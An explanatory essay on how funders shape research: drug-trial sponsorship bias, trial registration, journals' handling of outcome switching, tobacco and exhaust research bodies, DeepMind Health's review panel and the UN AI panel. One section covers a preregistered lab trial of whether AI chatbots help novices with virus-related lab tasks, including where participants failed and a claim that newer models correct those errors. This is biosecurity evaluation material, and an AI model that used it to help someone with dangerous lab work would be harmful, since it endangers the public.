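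Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies that had made such like-for-like comparisons, covering 2,725 trials. Overall, they found no significant link between commercial funding and the size of a treatment's effect. As planned in advance, they also separated the studies that looked only at who paid from those that looked at whether the funder could influence the trial. They found no exaggeration in the first group, but in the second, trials the funder could influence exaggerated the effect by 12% on average. They want this confirmed before anyone relies on it. If it holds, the funder's control over the trial matters more than its money, which would be encouraging for procedural rules, since they can limit control even when the commissioner has to pay.

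A larger project by many of the same researchers has assembled data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports the project's preliminary estimate that commercially funded trials exaggerate intervention effects by about 10%. That estimate comes from the largest of the 17 component studies, not from the main analysis.

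Oostrom made the closest comparison, using trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. Wyeth, for example, paid for 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in one of the three trials with other funders. Across all the drugs, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Manufacturers choosing better drugs to test cannot explain this difference, because the drugs were the same.

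Most of the difference seems to have arisen after the trials ended. Companies were much more likely to publish a trial when their drug had done well, whereas the result made little difference to publication for drugs without a sponsor. Oostrom estimated that unpublished trials could account for between half and nine-tenths of the sponsor's advantage, depending on how many there were and what they had found.

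Dose, trial length and recorded patient characteristics explained only about 4%. This fits poorly with Heres and colleagues' suspicions about doses. However, the margin of error is so wide that the true share could be as high as 45%, and Oostrom had no data on factors such as patients' other illnesses. Both accounts may be partly right, with design biasing some trials and selective publication biasing the literature as a whole.

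### Heart trials before and after registration

If much of the bias arises after the data are in, a fixed protocol should reduce it. Before trials were registered, a team could measure many outcomes and present the most flattering one as the purpose of the trial. The US government opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, in 2000 under a 1997 law. Researchers who register a trial must name its primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked. They can change the entry later, but the registry keeps the old versions.

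*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

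In 12 of the 25 later trials, the treatment had a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers had not had to declare a primary outcome in advance, they could have emphasized that measure instead and reported a success in about half of the trials, close to the earlier rate. Industry was still involved in the later trials, with companies contributing money or medicines to 23 of the 25.

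However, Kaplan and Irvin say that this before-and-after comparison cannot prove cause. Trials were not randomly assigned to registration, and any of three other changes could have lowered the success rate. Ordinary heart care had improved by 2000, which left a new treatment less room to help. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Reporting standards also became stricter around the same time.

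The later trials also measured different outcomes, but this cannot be the main explanation for the fall in the success rate. About half of the earlier trials used outcomes such as blood pressure or artery width, which a drug can usually shift more easily than it can prevent deaths, while only 4 of the later ones did. Yet among the trials in Kaplan and Irvin's list that measured deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events, the success rate still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

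Timing is a bigger problem for the idea that registration caused the fall. According to the start dates in the same list, 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before the registry opened, so many teams probably registered partway through. Registering then may still have fixed the primary outcome before anyone saw the results, but it is a weaker safeguard than registering before the first patient enrols. Because the institute was the main funder throughout, the fall is better evidence about researchers' freedom to choose outcomes than about sponsorship bias.

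Two studies bear more directly on sponsors. Oostrom found that the advantage of the sponsor's drug was significantly smaller after the journals' 2005 rule, though publication habits and the law on reporting results were changing at the same time. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of manipulation in 4,810 trials of drugs that were not yet approved. By convention, a result counts as significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time. If researchers manipulate or withhold results that narrowly miss this threshold, the number of reported results will jump just past it. Decker and Ottaviani found such a jump among trials registered after they had started, but not among those registered on time.

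The pattern held when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor, so it does not simply reflect honest companies registering early. But the more careful teams within a company may still be the ones that register on time. Decker and Ottaviani also cite less favourable evidence. One study found that the medical journals' rule had no effect on publication bias. In economics, registration alone made no difference to signs of manipulation, but a complete analysis plan did. ClinicalTrials.gov does not require such a plan, so a team can register its outcome and still decide later how to analyse it.

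### What registration leaves to the sponsor

Most heavily cited trials with industry funding favour the sponsor's product, even when the full protocol is available. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product. Among all the trials with some industry funding, the share was 90% where the full protocol was available and 84% where it was not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Heavily cited trials are probably more successful than average, so these figures overstate how often industry-funded trials in general favour the sponsor.

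This is what one would expect if sponsors' advantage comes partly from choosing what a trial tests. A company can register a trial of its drug against too high a dose of risperidone, follow the protocol exactly and report every outcome. Registration limits what researchers can do after seeing the data, but the sponsor chooses the comparator, the dose and the patients before registering.

Protecting the question requires giving someone other than the sponsor a say in it. Heres and colleagues suggested asking the rival manufacturer to propose the dose of its own drug, since it knows the drug best and has good reason to want it to do well. Independent experts could advise instead, if the report named them, or a regulator could read the protocol before the trial and correct obvious flaws. The current reporting guideline for trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, makes a weaker recommendation,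 that authors describe the funder's role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting so that readers can judge matters such as the choice of comparator.

### Who checks the protocol

Even the part of a trial that registration covers is safe only if someone compares the report with the protocol. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five were listed as endorsing CONSORT, which requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any changes.

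Of the 67 trials, 58 broke this rule. The trial papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues counted declared changes as correct, so teams were not marked down for openly improving their plans.

They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23.

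| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 | Warned readers not to rely on the project's assessments |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 | Corrected one trial |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 | Called the letters vague and repetitive |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 | Left the trials' authors to reply; average delay of 150 days |
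| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 | Said it had never required compliance with CONSORT |

Editors at *Annals* wrote that planned outcomes sometimes turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". This is true, but CONSORT already allows authors to change outcomes if they declare the changes. Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although the articles they published included unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* editors also said that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol. That comparison took Goldacre's team between one and seven hours per trial, and for more than half of the 67 trials the team could not find a protocol from before the trial began and had to rely on the registry entry.

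The project is limited as evidence about sponsors because it covered trials with all kinds of funding, and Goldacre and colleagues did not test whether the changes made the treatments look better. They cite an earlier review of 27 studies, eight of which had examined how switching affected statistical significance. In those eight, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. Many of the changes in Goldacre and colleagues' own sample may have been careless or harmless. Readers of the published articles cannot tell which, because the trialists did not report the changes there.

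The registry made the switching detectable, but neither the journals nor the government did much about it. US law requires many trials to register and report their results, yet Oostrom cites estimates that fewer than half comply and notes that the government had never imposed a fine. The journals were poorly placed to judge complaints, since a letter about a misreported trial is also a complaint about the editors who accepted it. Goldacre and colleagues therefore suggested that critics publish somewhere the journal does not control. They had planned to keep checking trials after the six weeks but stopped because of the workload and the rejected letters.

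## A laboratory trial of AI help with biology, funded by the industry's own association

In the summer of 2025, a research non-profit called Active Site tested whether AI helps beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. The trial was designed much like a drug trial, with access to AI in place of the drug, and the researchers registered their plan in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' association, paid part of the cost. Unlike a drug company, the Forum's members had reason to hope that the trial would find no effect.

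### Who paid, designed and approved

Before the results were available, the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced a large laboratory study comparing novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. The Forum was funding it together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. The announcement did not name the research team, but *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same comparison in the same class of laboratory and acknowledges grants from both funders, so it reports the same study. It also acknowledges the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

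Five people designed the trial, four from Active Site and one, Luca Righetti, from the evaluator METR. According to Hong and colleagues, the team consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. Hong and colleagues also thank staff at the Forum, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon for help with design and operations. The companies whose models were tested therefore had some say in how the trial worked, but the paper does not record what they suggested.

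The funders came closest to editorial control at publication. The Forum had promised that an "independent advisory board" of biosafety and security experts would decide whether and when to release the results. There was a good security reason for reviewing the results before release, but the Forum, the main industry funder, had a representative on the board, so the board was not independent of it. Sentinel Bio, the other funder, also had a representative. The two could not have outvoted the other eight members, and the funders may not have wanted the same result, since Sentinel Bio is a charity that works on pandemics and has little reason to play down the danger. The board did authorise publication.

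### The design and its amendments

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals, equipment and safety training, but no instructions for the experiments and no human help.

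The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The primary outcome was success at all three middle tasks, which the team called the core sequence. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions switched off. The staff who assessed the samples and analysed the data did not know which group each participant was in.

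The team registered the trial before it began. It registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial began, but before anyone analysing the data knew who had used AI. The team disclosed several changes in the paper. On the second day, it relaxed the standard that participants had to meet in the first task before moving on. When it found that successes were rare, it replaced the planned statistical test with one suited to small numbers. After the last session, it cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth, because participants had received too little material to reach the original amount.

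The team lowered the threshold after the data were in, which would normally be a warning sign. But the analysts could not know which group would gain from the change, and a lower threshold could only add successes, which makes a difference between the groups easier to detect. The team also declared the change, unlike most of the drug trialists Goldacre's team had found switching outcomes.

### The results and their uncertainty

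Four people in the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the AI group succeeded more often.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary outcome) | 5% | 7% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
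| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the core sequence, the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead.

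The trial could have detected only a very large benefit. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, raising the success rate from about 7% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

Several secondary results suggested some benefit. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, 80% of the AI group succeeded at that task, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a significant difference. The team tested four secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so this result needs some caution. The team also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for all but one, a larger share of the AI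 group than of the internet group reached the step. The steps are not independent evidence, though, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones.

In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. So the trial is decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but very weak evidence against a moderate one.

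### What forecasters had expected

At Active Site's request, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked 77 people to predict the trial's outcome before it was known. They were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

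| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters overestimated how well the beginners would do, and especially how much AI would help them. The virologists were the furthest off, though their median is uncertain because there were only 17 of them.

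These forecasts suggest that the funders were taking a real risk of bad news, unless they knew something that the experts did not. The typical forecaster expected AI to more than double the success rate, and a trial of this size would have had roughly a 70% chance of detecting a difference that large. If everyone had known that beginners would fail with or without AI, funding the trial would have been an easy way to get a reassuring headline.

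Three months later, 65 of the forecasters, now knowing the results, again estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked about an imagined repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded. In that case the median estimate was 0.7%.

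A small downward revision seems about right for a surprising but imprecise result. The forecasters overestimated what beginners could do with AI at a laboratory bench, but an earlier survey found the opposite error, so their surprise is not evidence that experts generally overrate AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025.

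### Where the funders' interests could still enter

The choice of models does not appear to favour a finding of low risk. The team picked the three companies whose models led on biology tests and added GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when they came out during the trial. Switching off the filters also made the models more dangerous than the versions ordinary customers used.

The trial's timing matters more. Righetti writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. The paper came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. A slow trial of a fast-changing product will nearly always produce results about models that are being replaced. If those results are reassuring, the companies benefit from the delay even though they didn't cause it. Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model.

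Task difficulty also affects the result, because if nearly everyone fails, the two groups will look alike whatever AI contributes. The team had based its sample size on expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the actual rates were far lower. Nothing suggests that anyone made the tasks hard on purpose, and Hong and colleagues say they had relied on expert advice and pilot tests that proved misleading.

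*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported a very different result for biology problems that novices could solve on a computer, using models of the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer roughly quadrupled. Both studies are informative, since an attacker would need planning as well as laboratory skill. But a company that wanted to reassure people would have reason to cite only the laboratory trial.

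A trial that is too small may miss a real effect. A drug company therefore has a reason to recruit enough patients to detect the benefit it hopes to advertise, but a commissioner hoping to find no added risk can gain from a small sample. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a laboratory trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, with eight participants and the finding "No evidence of uplift" (uplift is the improvement AI gives people over what they could do without it). A trial of eight people could hardly have detected uplift unless the effect was enormous. Active Site's trial was about 19 times as large and cost $1.9 million, but it was still too small for its primary outcome.

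Preregistration stopped the team from making the cell-growing result the headline after seeing the data, which would have exaggerated the danger, but it could not stop a team from registering an outcome that almost nobody would achieve. A protocol for a risk study could prevent this by stating beforehand how large an increase would be worrying, and by clearing the model only if the confidence interval excluded an increase of that size. Hong and colleagues note that the field has not agreed on what counts as a meaningful increase. If a doubling would be worrying, the trial's primary result is inconclusive.

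The last opportunity comes when people quote the result. The paper's abstract reports both the null result and the signs of benefit. So does the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reports no significant improvement but "modest gains in intermediate progress". Shorter versions tend to leave out the signs of benefit. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, titled an article *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, as if finding no significant difference meant there was no effect. SecureBio has no obvious reason to defend the models, so people can make this mistake without having an interest in the result. A company lobbying against regulation could make the same mistake and cite a rigorous, preregistered trial as support.

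### Newer models

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) with colleagues at SecureBio and the research institute RAND, gives the best reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models. The team went through the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set, which they could do entirely on a computer.

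Much of the failure came before the hands-on stage, and the models had often given wrong advice. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 as requesting the correct materials, and only 12 finished the task, which made a lack of practical skill seem the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their final attempt. The 12 successes are 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56.

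Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions. Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. They base this on transcripts and tests of the models, but people who receive better advice may still fail in the laboratory. The forecasters, who did not know about the reanalysis, expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against relying on inexperience as a defence, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills.

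## Separate panels: tobacco research, vehicle exhaust research, DeepMind Health and the UN

Preregistration leaves the choice of question to the commissioner. A panel of outside experts could instead choose both the question and who does the work. The US tobacco industry, vehicle makers jointly with their US regulator, the AI company DeepMind and the United Nations have all set up panels presented as independent. Nobody has compared such panels in a randomised trial, so the evidence comes from court records, the panels' own reports and what happened when findings were unwelcome.

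### The tobacco industry's advisory board

By 1953 several studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. In January 1954 the main US tobacco companies published a statement in hundreds of newspapers, promising to pay for research into smoking and health. They said a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" would direct the research, with an advisory board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry". The companies called the new body the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research (CTR).

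Much of the plan came from John W. Hill, who ran a large public relations firm. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the companies' chief executives that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because funding research would let them amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

The first scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a well-known geneticist who had once led the forerunner of the American Cancer Society. His associate director, Robert Hockett, had been the first scientific director of the sugar industry's research foundation, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts. University and hospital researchers applied to CTR for grants. The companies funded the grants, but the outside scientists on the advisory board chose who received them. Many grants went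 to able people for respectable work.

We know how the companies used this arrangement because the US government sued them in 1999 and obtained their internal documents. Few other commissioners have had to disclose theirs. After a nine-month trial, the US District Court for the District of Columbia made more than 4,000 findings of fact in 2006 and concluded that the government had proved an illegal racketeering enterprise by "overwhelming evidence" (*United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, 2016). An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of liability in 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

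The companies benefited from the topics the board chose to fund. It mostly supported basic research on how cancer and heart disease develop, and much less on whether cigarettes cause them. Little suspected that heredity explained a good deal of cancer. A grant for work on genes or viruses could produce excellent science from which smokers learned nothing about cigarettes. In 1991 Michael Cummings and colleagues published a survey of scientists with CTR grants, and virtually all of those who answered agreed that smoking was addictive and caused serious, often fatal diseases. The industry had not needed researchers who believed its public position, as long as they studied other questions.

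CTR also paid for "special projects" that never went through the advisory board. Industry lawyers helped choose these projects, partly to find and prepare scientists who could testify for the companies. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) discussed the projects together with the development of witnesses and described them as research "directed by Defendants' executives and lawyers". Lisa Bero and colleagues had described the lawyers' role in 1995, using leaked documents from Brown & Williamson, one of the companies. Because special projects and ordinary grants both carried CTR's name, the board's reputation could lend credibility to work it had never approved.

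The board also did not protect researchers who found something damaging. Freddy Homburger, whose laboratory exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke under a CTR contract, later testified that CTR representatives had pressed him not to describe growths in the animals' throats as cancer and had threatened his funding. This is one man's testimony, but it fits the court's broader conclusion. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes Kessler's finding that the companies "suppressed research" and destroyed documents.

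The companies gained most from the programme's existence. Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described the industry's strategy of the previous twenty years in a 1972 memo, which the wiki SourceWatch reproduces from the court's findings. He wrote that the industry had created doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", while encouraging objective research. The research did not have to reach any conclusion to serve this strategy. As long as eminent scientists were still at work, the companies could tell the public that the question was open, and this sounded more convincing the more honest and distinguished the board was.

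CTR closed under the industry's 1998 legal settlement with the US states. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the 2006 ruling then barred the companies from recreating it in another form. The advisory board had controlled only which applications to fund, and the companies had influenced the science through nearly all the other decisions.

### The Health Effects Institute

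In the late 1970s, vehicle makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each had reason to doubt research funded by the other. In 1980 they founded the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Massachusetts that studies the health effects of air pollution. Each side has typically supplied about half of the institute's core budget.

An independent board governs the institute. Its first chair was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had fired during the Watergate affair. Under the board, a Research Committee sets priorities and selects and oversees studies. A separate Review Committee, which has no part in selecting or overseeing studies, writes a commentary on each final report's strengths and weaknesses, and the institute publishes the commentary with the report. The people who chose a study therefore do not have to judge whether it was a good choice. The sponsors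 can comment on the institute's research plans, but they do not select the studies or approve the conclusions.

The institute's best-known test involved the Harvard Six Cities study. In 1993 Douglas Dockery and colleagues reported on 8,111 adults they had followed for 14 to 16 years. After adjusting for smoking and other factors, they found that the death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, was 26% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. Death rates rose with levels of fine particles, which come from vehicles, power stations and factories. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one based on American Cancer Society data when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

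Industry groups disputed the findings and demanded the data. Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, so it asked the Health Effects Institute to organise an independent reanalysis. The institute appointed an expert panel, which held an open competition and chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. Krewski's team had full access to the data from both studies. It checked the records and repeated the original calculations, then tried other statistical models and added factors the Harvard researchers had left out, such as local climate and income.

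The team published its results in 2000. It put the difference between the two cities at 28%, almost the same as Harvard's 26%, and the association held in most of the alternative models. The reanalysis also found that the association was stronger among people with less education. In the American Cancer Society data, sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal and oil, was also linked to deaths. When the team accounted for this gas, the link between particles and deaths weakened.

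Half of the institute's money came from an industry that would have preferred weaker findings, but the other half came from an agency whose new limits depended on the original findings, so the result was good news for one of the sponsors. The institute has also published results that were awkward for the regulator. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University whose work the institute had funded found that a software problem had inflated their estimates of how many deaths followed short-term rises in particle pollution. In 2003 the institute published corrected analyses in which the main estimate had fallen by roughly half.

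Some critics question what a reanalysis can achieve. Krewski's team used the original data, so it could not make up for the small number of cities or for unrecorded differences between them. It also finished three years after the EPA had set its limits. The reanalysis convinced many scientists but not the people who stood to lose from regulation. Outsiders still could not see the raw data, and opponents of the limits kept calling the studies "secret science". In 2013 a committee of the US House of Representatives subpoenaed the EPA for the data.

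A funder can also benefit from the institute's caution. In 1999 an expert panel at the institute judged that studies of railway workers were not good enough to estimate how much diesel exhaust raised the risk of lung cancer. Another of its panels concluded only in 2015 that newer studies of miners and truck drivers could support such estimates. Engine makers could cite the earlier verdict as a reason to wait. That does not make the verdict wrong, and the EPA's own 2002 assessment of diesel exhaust offered no numerical estimate either. But a body that exists to do research will tend to recommend more of it, and the resulting delay is worth money to a company facing regulation, as it was to the tobacco companies.

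### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health division in February 2016. Its main product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of acute kidney injury. Streams did not yet use AI. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app, and this became a scandal after *New Scientist* wrote about the agreement in April 2016.

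DeepMind had already announced a panel of nine outsiders who would review its health division's work every year. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the company, appointed all nine. They included the editor of *The Lancet*, a venture capitalist and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament whom the members elected as chair. Suleyman wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us" and that he had known none of the members beforehand.

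Once appointed, members of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had more freedom than almost any AI assessor today. According to the panel's first annual report (2017), they signed a short pledge instead of the usual non-disclosure agreement. They could talk to the press whenever they liked, had their own secretariat, and set their own agenda. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. OpenAI's published contract terms, by contrast, require an assessor to get written approval before publishing results.

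DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year and had no say in whom the panel hired. The panel spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference. The members received only travel expenses. Hetan Shah, director of the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement in comments that the Science Media Centre collected, and urged other companies handling sensitive data to do something similar.

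The panel spent the money on skills it lacked, hiring a law firm, a consultancy that studies how people use equipment, and a security company, First Base Technologies, which it picked from three candidates. It asked doctors' professional colleges to suggest clinicians who could judge the medical projects. First Base spent two weeks on its review, visited the data centre and found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity. The panel published its consultants' reports as appendices, so readers could check its summaries. Suleyman also contributed a foreword. He and a colleague, Dominic King, later stressed that he had written it before he saw the panel's report (Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*).

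The panel largely cleared DeepMind in the scandal over patient records. Its lawyers concluded that the company had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf and had broken neither its contracts nor its duty of confidence. Any breach of data protection law was therefore the hospital's responsibility. The panel had no authority to review the hospital and had not discussed the matter with it.

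Two days before the panel published this, the British data protection regulator had ruled on the same transfer. The two verdicts were compatible, although journalists set them against each other, as in ITPro's *Review agrees that DeepMind-NHS deal "lacked clarity"*. The regulator found that the hospital had handed over the records illegally, as BloombergQuint's *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says* (2018) later recalled, whereas the panel had asked only whether DeepMind had met its own obligations. A reviewer who may examine only one party to a deal can honestly clear that party even when the deal was unlawful, and freedom to publish and hire does not make up for such a narrow scope.

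The panel did criticize DeepMind in 2017. It found that the original agreement with the hospital had been unclear, and that DeepMind had not done enough to answer the public's fear that Google would get the records, although the panel found no sign that Google had. DeepMind had underestimated how hard it would be to introduce Streams in hospitals that had not helped to design it. It had not worked out what would happen if managers used the app's records to judge their staff, or lawyers used them in court. Clinicians in surgical gloves could not operate the screen. DeepMind could fix most of these problems without changing its plans, and the panel also gave it much praise.

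Access did not guarantee that the reviewers understood what they saw. Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that members seemed unsure at their own press briefing about how the company applied AI to health data. The panel admitted that nine busy people working without pay could hardly follow every project. It called unpaid service unsustainable and Suleyman's way of choosing members "ad hoc".

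The panel considered asking a foundation to pay its members, but expected people to ask why a charity should save DeepMind money. It preferred a fee from DeepMind, provided that members had fixed terms and were appointed more independently. This is a sensible compromise, because a reviewer with a fixed term has less to fear from the company that pays the fee, but it does not settle who would appoint the members.

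In its second report, in June 2018, the panel went further and asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money, how close it was to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and whether it might gain a monopoly (Lovett, in *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat*). These questions concerned the company's strategy, so DeepMind could not answer them by improving an app. King (2018) welcomed the panel's "robust challenges" in the company's reply, *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*.

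Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to a new health division at Google. The company did not continue the panel because it regarded it as a structure for a British unit that would no longer exist in the same form. There is no evidence that DeepMind closed the panel because of its questions, and the reorganisation explains the decision well enough. Still, the move bore directly on the panel's questions about Alphabet, and it ended the review without DeepMind having to censor it. The reviewers had no power to examine the move, delay it or stay on afterwards.

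### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly, not a company, established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to write a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts outside the military. The panel can also publish shorter briefs on subjects it chooses.

The UN's *FAQ* describes how it picked the members. An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General proposed 40 people, chosen for their expertise and for a balance of regions, disciplines and sexes, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country could have more than two members. Their term runs until February 2029, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The members elected their own co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist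 Maria Ressa. A UN office provides the secretariat, but the UN says it neither directs the scientific work nor approves the findings.

This procedure kept AI companies from choosing the panel, but its members still include a senior director at Google DeepMind and a scientist at Microsoft (CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*). Governments have interests too. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*). Companies employ so many AI specialists that a panel with no ties to them would lack much of the expertise. To address such conflicts, the UN has members serve as individuals and disclose their financial, professional and personal interests.

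The first detailed criticism came in July 2026, just after the panel's preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the panel had named its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune. But it had not published how much each gave, on what conditions, or any declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues said this was not evidence of capture, but they objected that the panel expected the public to take its independence on trust.

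They also questioned how the panel had chosen its topics and evidence. The report emphasized catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI and gave much less space to the harms of systems already in use. The panel had not explained how it set these priorities, which matched the research interests of some of its best-known members. It warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The report presented a broad consensus among 40 experts and acknowledged disagreement only by remarking that "no member endorses every point". These criticisms matter more than the missing sums, because a panel without financial conflicts of interest can still take its view of the risks from the industry or from a few strong personalities.

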